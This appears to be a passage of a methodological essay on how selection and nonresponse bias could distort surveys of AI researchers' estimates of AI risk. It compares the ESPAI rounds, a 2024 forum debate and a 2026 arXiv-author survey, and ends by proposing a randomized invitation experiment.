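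Selection would have to be stronger for the median among everyone invited to be zero. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at least 64% gave a non-zero risk. People who see a non-zero risk would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to answer as people who put the risk at zero.

### The 2024 Forum exchange

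In 2024, AI Impacts posted the results of the 2023 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued in the comments about how strong selection could be. A commenter called Lilly started the argument by doubting the value of any survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly thought this one was especially likely to be biased, because many AI researchers are not very worried about AI risk, might not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently.

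Lilly was not persuaded that low response rates are normal for expert surveys. The organisers cited a typical rate of 26%, which is well above this survey's 15%, and few other surveys probably paid as much. Lilly also doubted that such a broad group of authors were all experts on the questions.

The critic proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. Lilly estimated that the organisers had spent about $138,000 paying participants, and argued that a smaller sample could cost less and get a better response. Another commenter objected that 4,000 payments of $100 would total $400,000. The reply was that only respondents would be paid, so even a 30% response rate would cost $120,000.

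The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied by estimating how large the bias might be. In the survey, 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome like extinction. If concerned people were three times as likely to answer, he wrote, the true share would be about 20% (the formula gives 18%). He thought this would be a significant revision but comparable to other sources of error in the survey.

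This comparison seems a little generous, judging by the survey's own data. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. A selection ratio of 1.7 would turn a true share of 38% into 51%, so a ratio of 3 would shift the share more than the choice of question did.

Christiano mainly argued that a ratio of 3 is implausible, and that even 2 would surprise him. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to have such a large effect on who took it. The experiments on topic interest mentioned earlier support him, since they found that interest raised the odds of cooperating by only about 40%, a selection ratio of about 1.3. To get a ratio of 3 at a 15% response rate, concern would have to raise the odds of answering by about 300%. A ratio of 2 would need an increase of about 130%.

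The Harvard event described earlier is a rough example of stronger selection. The median audience answer in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was 40–60%, so at least half of the audience put the risk at 25% or higher, compared with 26% of ESPAI's respondents in 2024. If the audience had come from a population with the same opinions as those respondents, people with estimates that high would have been at least 2.8 times as likely to attend as everyone else. This is only an illustration, because the real populations were different. Still, a vague email offering $50 should produce much less selection than an advertised talk about human extinction.

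Christiano also thought that a ratio of 2 would imply "a very serious piranha problem". In statistics, the piranha problem is that one outcome cannot have many large, independent causes, just as a small tank cannot hold many piranhas. If each of seven unrelated traits doubled the chance of answering, and half of all researchers had each trait, an average response rate of 15% would require people with all seven traits to answer more than 100% of the time.

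This is a good reason to doubt that a trait picked at random doubles response, but as many as six traits could still do so, and an opinion about AI is an obvious candidate in a survey about AI.

Christiano took as his benchmark the largest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, which he put at a factor of about 1.5. He estimated that if concern about AI affected response that strongly, in either direction, the true figure might be 30% or 50% instead of 40%, and the formula gives about the same range. But the gap between sectors may have been as large as the factor of 1.9 calculated earlier, which would widen his range to between 26% and 56%. The link between sector and response could also come from company rules or salaries, so it may be a poor guide to how much an opinion affects response.

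Christiano's range is reasonable for the share of people who are concerned, but it doesn't show that the 5% median is robust to selection. The topic-interest experiments suggest a ratio of about 1.3, and the median would fall below 5% if the ratio exceeded 1.37. At 1.3, about 51% of researchers would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with the published 57.8%. The median would still be 5%, but by a margin smaller than the sampling error.

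AI Impacts calls it "highly implausible" that participation by highly motivated, worried researchers produced the 5% median. That seems right, but the median could have resulted if everyone with an estimate of 5% or more had been somewhat more likely to respond than those with lower estimates.

Grace replied that the invitation had not been very specific about the topic, which Lilly agreed was the right decision. Grace also said that the $100 offer described earlier had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Lilly accepted only that the extra money had not helped much.

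Grace's experience is a reason to doubt that $100 would double the response rate, but we can't tell how strong a reason without the number of people in each group. It is consistent with the 2023 pilot, in which $50 clearly raised response compared with no payment, because the second $50 may have less effect than the first. Neither result shows what nonrespondents think.

Lilly then cited the common standard that a response rate below about 70% raises concerns about bias. Some medical journals require a rate above 60% or 65% to publish a survey. Response rates are a poor guide to bias, but a high rate does limit how large the bias can be. If 40% of respondents are concerned and the response rate is 70%, the true share must be between 28% and 58%, and the selection ratio cannot exceed 1.7, which rules out Christiano's threefold effect.

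Lilly's own proposal would not have met this standard. Even at a 30% response rate, the worst-case bounds would be 12% and 82%, and a selection ratio of almost 5 would still be possible. The smaller sample would be more useful alongside the main survey than in place of it. Christiano agreed that paying a smaller group more could be a good way to measure the bias. If the better-paid group answered at a much higher rate and was clearly less worried, the organisers would have evidence of selection on concern.

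Grace also asked why Lilly believed that many AI researchers were unconcerned, and why the source of that belief would be less biased than the survey. Lilly's impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom said that ESPAI's results did not match what friends and colleagues in the field thought. Christiano's impression was that academic opinion was broadly consistent with the survey.

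Such impressions are weak evidence on either side. If 40% of the field were concerned, a professor who asked ten randomly chosen colleagues would still have a 17% chance of finding two or fewer who were concerned. Friends are also a more selected group than the authors who answered an email.

Christiano also argued that nonresponse does less harm to comparisons between questions and to changes over time. For changes over time, this holds if the selection ratio stays the same, because the ratio then multiplies the odds equally in both years. Across the three versions of the extinction question combined, about 46.5% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, against 51% in 2024. The odds rose by a factor of 1.2, so a selection ratio 1.2 times as high in 2024 could account for the whole increase. A change of that size is possible, because the response rate fell by a quarter to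 a third from 2023 to 2024, depending on how failed emails are counted, and the series became better known. It is unclear whether the ratio rose or fell, though, and Christiano said it was also unclear whether press coverage of earlier surveys would attract worried people or put them off.

The exchange ended without agreement. Lilly admitted to wanting to believe the results but still thought they should hardly change anyone's mind. Christiano thought people's lack of serious thought about the subject was a much larger problem for interpreting the survey than nonresponse.

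### Tipping points for correlations

The same method works for correlations, though neither side in the exchange discussed them. An analyst can divide the observed odds ratio by a range of plausible selection factors (the selection ratio among people with the trait divided by the selection ratio among people without it) and find the factor at which the association disappears.

Suppose 1,000 researchers answer a survey. Half of the 400 who have studied AI risk are concerned about it, compared with a third of the 600 who have not. The odds of concern are 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 2.59. The analyst can divide both ends of the interval by the same factor.

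| Selection factor | Corrected odds ratio | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.93 to 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.54 to 2.59 |
| 1.3 | 1.54 | 1.19 to 1.99 |
| 1.54 | 1.30 | 1.00 to 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.86 |

The association disappears at a selection factor of 2, equal to the observed odds ratio. It stops being statistically significant at about 1.54, and a careful report would give both values. At a factor of 3, the true association would be reversed.

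Quite different response patterns can produce a factor of 2, and some very strong patterns do not. The next table shows three ways the same 1,000 answers could have come from about 6,670 invitations, a response rate of 15%. The upper rows show how likely each group was to answer.

| | Answers | Strong selection on concern alone | One keen group | Opposite selection in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
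| Studied AI risk, concerned | 200 | 33% | 27% | 22.5% |
| Studied AI risk, not concerned | 200 | 11% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Not studied, concerned | 200 | 33% | 13.5% | 11.25% |
| Not studied, not concerned | 400 | 11% | 13.5% | 15% |
| True share concerned | – | 18% | 33% | 40% |
| True odds ratio | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When concern triples everyone's chance of answering, the survey's 40% is more than double the true share. But the selection ratio is 3 both among people who have studied AI risk and among people who haven't, so the selection factor is 1 and the odds ratio is correct.

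In one scenario, people who have studied AI risk and are concerned about it are twice as likely to answer the survey as anyone else. This raises the survey's estimate of overall concern by only 7 percentage points, but it creates the entire association between having studied AI risk and being concerned about it.

The last pattern is harder to notice. Among people who have studied AI risk, those who are concerned are 1.5 times as likely to answer as those who aren't. Among people who haven't studied it, the concerned are three quarters as likely to answer, perhaps because they find the subject unpleasant. The two effects cancel out in the average, so the survey's 40% is exactly right, and an organiser who compared it with the true share of concerned researchers would find nothing wrong, even though the true odds ratio is 1.

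The same identity gives the weakest selection that could remove the association. If no group's propensity to respond is more than R times another's, the selection factor cannot exceed R × R. Selection therefore cannot fully explain an odds ratio of 2 if the four propensities differ by less than a factor of 1.41. Reaching the limit would require an odd pattern, in which worried people who have studied AI risk and unworried people who haven't are equally likely to respond, and everyone else is less likely to. If concern never makes anyone less likely to respond, removing an odds ratio of 2 requires that, among people who have studied AI risk, the worried be at least twice as likely to respond as the unworried.

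To produce an observed odds ratio of 2 by itself, selection would have to be well above the ratio of 1.3 suggested by the experiments on topic interest. If a ratio of 1.3 applied only to people who had studied AI risk, the true odds ratio would be about 1.5. So an observed odds ratio of 2 would probably reflect some real association, while one of 1.2 or 1.3 could easily come from selection alone.

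Experience in the field, for example, is weakly associated with AI risk estimates. In the 2023 ESPAI, 51.4% of people who had worked in their area for at least ten years gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. If the experienced group made up a fifth of respondents, the share among the rest was 59.4%, and the odds ratio for experienced people relative to others was 0.72.

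Selection alone could produce this association only if the selection ratio were 1.4 times as high among less experienced researchers as among experienced ones. If it were 1.3 times as high, the true odds ratio would be 0.94, which is close to no association. The difference could also go the other way, because busy senior researchers may need a stronger reason to answer. If the selection ratio were 1.3 times as high among experienced researchers, the true odds ratio would be 0.56, and they would be even less worried, relative to others, than the survey suggests.

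## Comparing surveys that recruited differently

Organisers cannot measure selection from one survey's answers, but a second survey can reveal part of it. If two surveys ask the same population the same question at about the same time, the true odds of concern are equal, so any difference beyond chance comes from who answered:

odds of concern in survey A ÷ odds of concern in survey B = selection ratio in A ÷ selection ratio in B

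When the two surveys agree, their selection ratios are equal but need not be 1. If concerned people are twice as likely as others to answer each survey, the results will match and both will overstate concern. The same reasoning applies to correlations, with odds ratios in place of odds and selection factors in place of selection ratios.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between surveys is evidence against selection bias only if they used matching questions and recruited in ways that should change who takes part. The median probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the same project ran all three rounds and emailed researchers who had published at overlapping sets of venues, so a bias in the first round probably continued into the later ones.

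Differences in question wording also make surveys hard to compare. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 ESPAI. The 2021 paper's questionnaire described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, goals that few engineers would oppose. ESPAI's definition is narrower and gives research on long-term existential risks as an example. The 21-point gap could come from the wording, from who answered or from a change of opinion.

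An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews comes closer to a useful comparison. Almost 40% of its 103 respondents, who had all written or contributed to AI papers, thought the development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the 2024 ESPAI, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The poll's 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 49%, so the results are compatible. But the surveys were nearly two years apart, and a change in opinion could have cancelled out a difference in selection.

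Matching numbers mean even less when the organisers chose people for their views. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, a group that ESPAI mostly misses. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and ESPAI's 2024 median was 10%. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented.

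### The survey of arXiv authors

The best-known challenge to ESPAI is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a survey that a University College London team ran in June and July 2024, between the 2023 and 2024 ESPAI rounds. The team looked for authors on arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal.

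O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). These papers had 165,226 authors. The team invited a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This sampling frame is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team chose arXiv partly because researchers outside universities use it.

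The table compares the survey with the 2023 ESPAI, giving every percentage as a share of emails sent. The ESPAI figure for people who opened the survey relies on AI Impacts' estimate that 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none.

| | O'Donovan and colleagues | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Authors of arXiv papers in four categories, 2020–2024 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
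| Emails sent | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| Opened or started | 7,595 (7.6%) | ~3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | ~2,640 (13.2%) |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

Respondents were given an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

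### Checking the criticisms

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI mainly for its questions. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series.

Their first objection has some force, although Grace and colleagues make much the same point when they warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. The second is mostly wrong. The 2023 paper shows how widely the answers vary, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The survey also asked about 11 possible problems, including misinformation and inequality, so it covered other kinds of risk. But the organisers wrote that list, so the answers don't show what researchers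 would have mentioned unprompted.

AI Impacts criticised the London survey in turn in October 2025, about five months before the 2026 paper appeared. It objected mainly to the sample, citing a 4% response rate compared with ESPAI's 15%, no apparent effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, a "not transparent" method of selecting the population, and the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys.

The 4% is correct, but it was calculated differently from ESPAI's 15%. It divides the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed by all the emails they sent, while the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes emails that failed to deliver. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Dividing the number of people who finished by the number of emails sent gives 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 13.2% for ESPAI. By that measure,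 ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times as high, rather than nearly four times.

The 20% figure is also correct, since O'Donovan and colleagues dropped 1,058 of the 5,318 completed surveys. They say they kept only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. If the software sent people who clicked "no" straight to the last page, it may have recorded them as finished although they had answered nothing, and excluding them would be harmless. ESPAI's 2024 round later discarded 23% of its responses because of mistaken invitations, so a large exclusion is not in itself a sign of bias.

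AI Impacts' complaint about transparency no longer holds, since the 2026 paper names the categories, the dates and the number of authors. O'Donovan and colleagues do not explain how they found the email addresses or report how many failed. They call their method "purposive, convenience sampling", which makes it sound less rigorous than it was, because they chose whom to invite at random from a defined list.

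The complaint about nonresponse is the strongest. O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders to try to reduce it, but they report no comparison with people who did not answer, and say only that some self-selection is likely. They note that Bao and colleagues got a similar response rate (8%) in a survey of AI scientists. That shows that a low rate is normal for unpaid surveys of this kind, but it doesn't show that the people who answered were typical.

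### Why both results can be true

The London survey's 3% does not conflict with ESPAI's 5% or 10%, because the first is a share of respondents and the second is a probability. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of ESPAI respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 43% thought so about AI causing a catastrophe. Yet respondents to the same survey gave a median extinction risk of 10%. Optimistic respondents can also give sizeable risk estimates. Of the 2023 respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This is consistent with the London survey, in which 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its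 risks.

A simple example reproduces both figures. Suppose 47% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher, as in the 2023 ESPAI's general extinction question. If 6% of them and 1% of the other researchers named existential risk as their main worry, the overall share would be 3.4%.

Selection could not explain the whole difference even if the two questions measured the same thing. Suppose only 3.4% of the researchers ESPAI invited put the risk at 10% or higher. With a response rate of 15.0%, they would have made up at most 23% of respondents (3.4 ÷ 15.0), even if all of them had answered, but ESPAI found 47%.

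Selection could still have affected the 3.4% somewhat. If people whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely as others to answer the London survey, the true share would be 6.6%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 1.7%. Either error is small compared with the effect of asking for a single worry.

The coding of the answers matters about as much. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she was the main coder and that sorting the answers required subjective judgment. The team coded existential risk (3.4%) separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" worries (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). ESPAI's question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so some answers in the other four categories belong with existential risk. Together the five categories come to at most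 12%, and probably less, because the coders could put one answer in up to three categories.

The existential-risk category also looks less marginal given how finely the team divided the answers. There were 51 categories, and each answer fell into nearly 1.4 of them on average, so the average category would cover about 2.7% of answers. Existential risk was slightly above that, and the most common worry reached only 10.6%.

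### What the two surveys agree on

Comparing the surveys on respondents' traits is more useful. Karanam reports that the 3% was about the same in universities and in industry, and in the 2023 ESPAI both groups gave a median extinction risk of 5%. The two teams used different sampling frames and very different questions, and only one paid respondents, so it would be something of a coincidence if bias had hidden the same sector difference in both surveys.

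The London survey had a reasonable chance of finding such a difference. About 23% of its respondents worked in industry or government. With 3,718 answers, a comparison between that group and everyone else had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2 percentage points, such as 3% against 5%. However, both surveys leave out company researchers who don't publish. If those researchers are more worried than their colleagues who publish, both surveys would miss the difference, and their agreement would not be evidence against it.

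O'Donovan and colleagues found a much clearer association with another trait, the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. About half of their respondents held this belief, though the questionnaire did not define AGI. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The odds ratio is about 5, but the 1% is about nine people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 2.6 to 10. Even at the low end, selection could explain the association only if the factor by which worry raised the chance of answering was 2.6 times as large among those who agreed as among those who disagreed, which is hard to believe of an unpaid survey about AI in general.

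A survey by Bao and colleagues also found mixed feelings about AI. As O'Donovan and colleagues describe it, the survey found 2,352 AI scientists through Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and 41% of them saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Together with ESPAI's 64%, this suggests that mixed feelings are common in the field, not just among the people who respond to ESPAI. But all three teams sent unexpected emails to published researchers, and those with no interest in AI's effects on society could easily have ignored them.

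### Did opinion change, or participation?

ESPAI's response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and 10% in the following rounds. The median answer to the general extinction question was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in 2024. The median may have risen because researchers became more worried or because unworried researchers became less willing to answer.

If true opinion did not change between two rounds, the odds of concern among respondents can change only because the selection ratio did. So the change in selection needed to explain a trend is the ratio of the odds in the two years. This gives the factor of 1.2 mentioned earlier for the extinction questions, on which the share giving at least 10% rose from about 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024:

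(0.51 ÷ 0.49) ÷ (0.465 ÷ 0.535) = 1.04 ÷ 0.87 = 1.2

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.05 to 1.36, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a small change in participation could produce the same result. If 40% of researchers were concerned in both years, 16.0% of the concerned and 12.3% of the others would have answered in 2023, counting all emails sent. In 2024, the rates would have been 13.1% and 8.4%. Participation would have fallen by 18% among the concerned and 32% among the others, so the survey would show a rise in concern even though there was none.

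The next table repeats this calculation for other ESPAI results. The last column shows how strong selection on each answer would have to be in the later round, as a multiple of its strength in the earlier round, if opinion had stayed the same.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research should have higher priority | 47% (2016) | 70% (2023) | 2.6 |
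| At least 10% for an extremely bad outcome | 48% (2022) | 38% (2023) | 0.7 |
| At least 10% on the extinction questions | 46.5% (2023) | 51% (2024) | 1.2 |
| Safety research should have higher priority | 70% (2023) | 72% (2024) | 1.1 |
| False information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% (2023) | 83% (2024) | 0.8 |
| "Much slower" progress would be best | 4.8% (2023) | 9% (2024) | 2.0 |

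Support for safety research almost certainly grew after 2016. For a change in who responded to explain the trend alone, supporters' likelihood of responding, relative to opponents', would have to have risen to 2.6 times its earlier level.

The second row shows a drop in concern that was larger than the later rise but gets much less attention. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, but only 149 people answered it in 2022. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.3, so the similar means are weak evidence that concern was stable. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which might have affected the answers.

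Concern fell that year on the question that nearly all respondents answered, and the response rate also fell, from 17% to 15%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a lower response rate left a more worried sample.

Other answers from 2024 also fit poorly with a general influx of worried people. Concern about false information fell slightly. The total share who preferred slower progress barely changed, from 34.7% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, but within that group, answers shifted from "somewhat slower" to "much slower". Participation could explain this shift only if the survey gained people who wanted AI to slow down a lot and lost people who wanted it to slow down a little. It seems more natural that some researchers hardened their views. Still, none of these questions is about extinction, and the answers to them can't rule out a change as small as a selection ratio 1.2 times as high.

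### Venues and repeat respondents

ESPAI's expansion from two venues to six in 2023 seems to have mattered little, since respondents from the original two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. If they made up half of the 2,704 people who answered the question about outcomes, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points between them and everyone else. A gap of that size would change the overall result by about 2.5 points, so the new venues cannot account for the 10-point fall in concern from 2022 to 2023.

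This check tests only the effect of the sampling frame. Everyone in it chose to answer the same invitation in the same year, so if worried people were overrepresented among respondents from all six venues, the two groups would still match. The check also doesn't help explain the rise in 2024, because the organisers used the same six venues again.

Repeat invitations matter more when a survey uses the same venues twice. AI Impacts accepts that some people presumably remember earlier rounds, but argues that expanding to six venues in 2023 reduced their share. That share should have risen in 2024, because anyone who published at these venues in both 2022 and 2023 would have been on both invitation lists. Some of them would have known before opening the email that the survey asked about extinction.

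AI Impacts' account of its methods gives no results for people who answered in more than one year, although the organisers could probably identify them from their email addresses. Their answers would be the most direct evidence of a change in opinion, because the same individuals are in both samples. Suppose a quarter of the 2024 addresses, about 5,000, had also been on the 2023 list. Around 690 of these people would have answered in 2023, and if 40% of them answered again, there would be about 275 pairs of answers. If the changes in individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing these pairs could detect an average change of about 3.4 points. The mean answer to the general question rose by only 2.1 points, which this comparison might miss.

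The same list also includes people who ignored the survey in 2023 but answered it in 2024, a rare sample of earlier nonrespondents. If they were much less worried in 2024 than the people who answered both times, that would suggest the 2023 sample was too worried to be representative. But there are only about 240 of them, so the organisers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points in the share who were concerned.

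Organisers can also simulate the lower 2024 response rate with data they already have, by keeping only the first three quarters of the 2023 respondents. If this raised the share giving at least 10% from 46.5% to 51%, lower participation could explain the whole trend. For that to happen, the share among the excluded respondents would have to be only 33%, a difference that would be obvious in about 660 answers. The test assumes that the people who dropped out in 2024 resembled the slowest respondents of 2023, which may not be true.

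### An experiment with varied invitations

Comparisons between existing surveys leave too many differences uncontrolled. A better design would use one sampling frame and one questionnaire, and randomize only the invitation. Half of the researchers might receive ESPAI's vague email about the future of AI progress, while the other half receive one that says the survey is about AI's risks to society. A clear difference between the two groups' answers would show that the stated topic affects who responds.

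The questionnaire would have to look identical in both groups, with no reminder of the invitation, or people might adjust their answers to what they thought the organisers wanted. It should include ESPAI's extinction question and the open question about people's greatest worry, in random order. The organisers could then see how many people who put the risk of extinction at 10% name something else as their main concern, which would settle most of the argument between AI Impacts and the London team.

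A selection ratio 1.2 times as high in one group as in the other could explain ESPAI's 2024 result. To detect a difference of that size, the experiment would need about 1,900 answers to each invitation, or about 3,800 in total. ESPAI has never had that many, but the London team's list would be long enough, since its 99,516 emails produced over 5,000 completed surveys without any payment. Differences in correlations would be harder to detect. With 2,000 answers to each invitation and a trait that 30% of researchers have, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the odds ratio between the trait and concern were at least about 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other.

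A second random split could vary payment and reminders to produce a high and a low response rate in the same month, so that changes in opinion over time could not explain a difference between the groups. If concern were equally common in both groups, a falling response rate would be a poor explanation for ESPAI's trend. Repeating one of the invitations unchanged every year would make the years easier to compare, although even an identical email may attract different people once the survey has been in the news.
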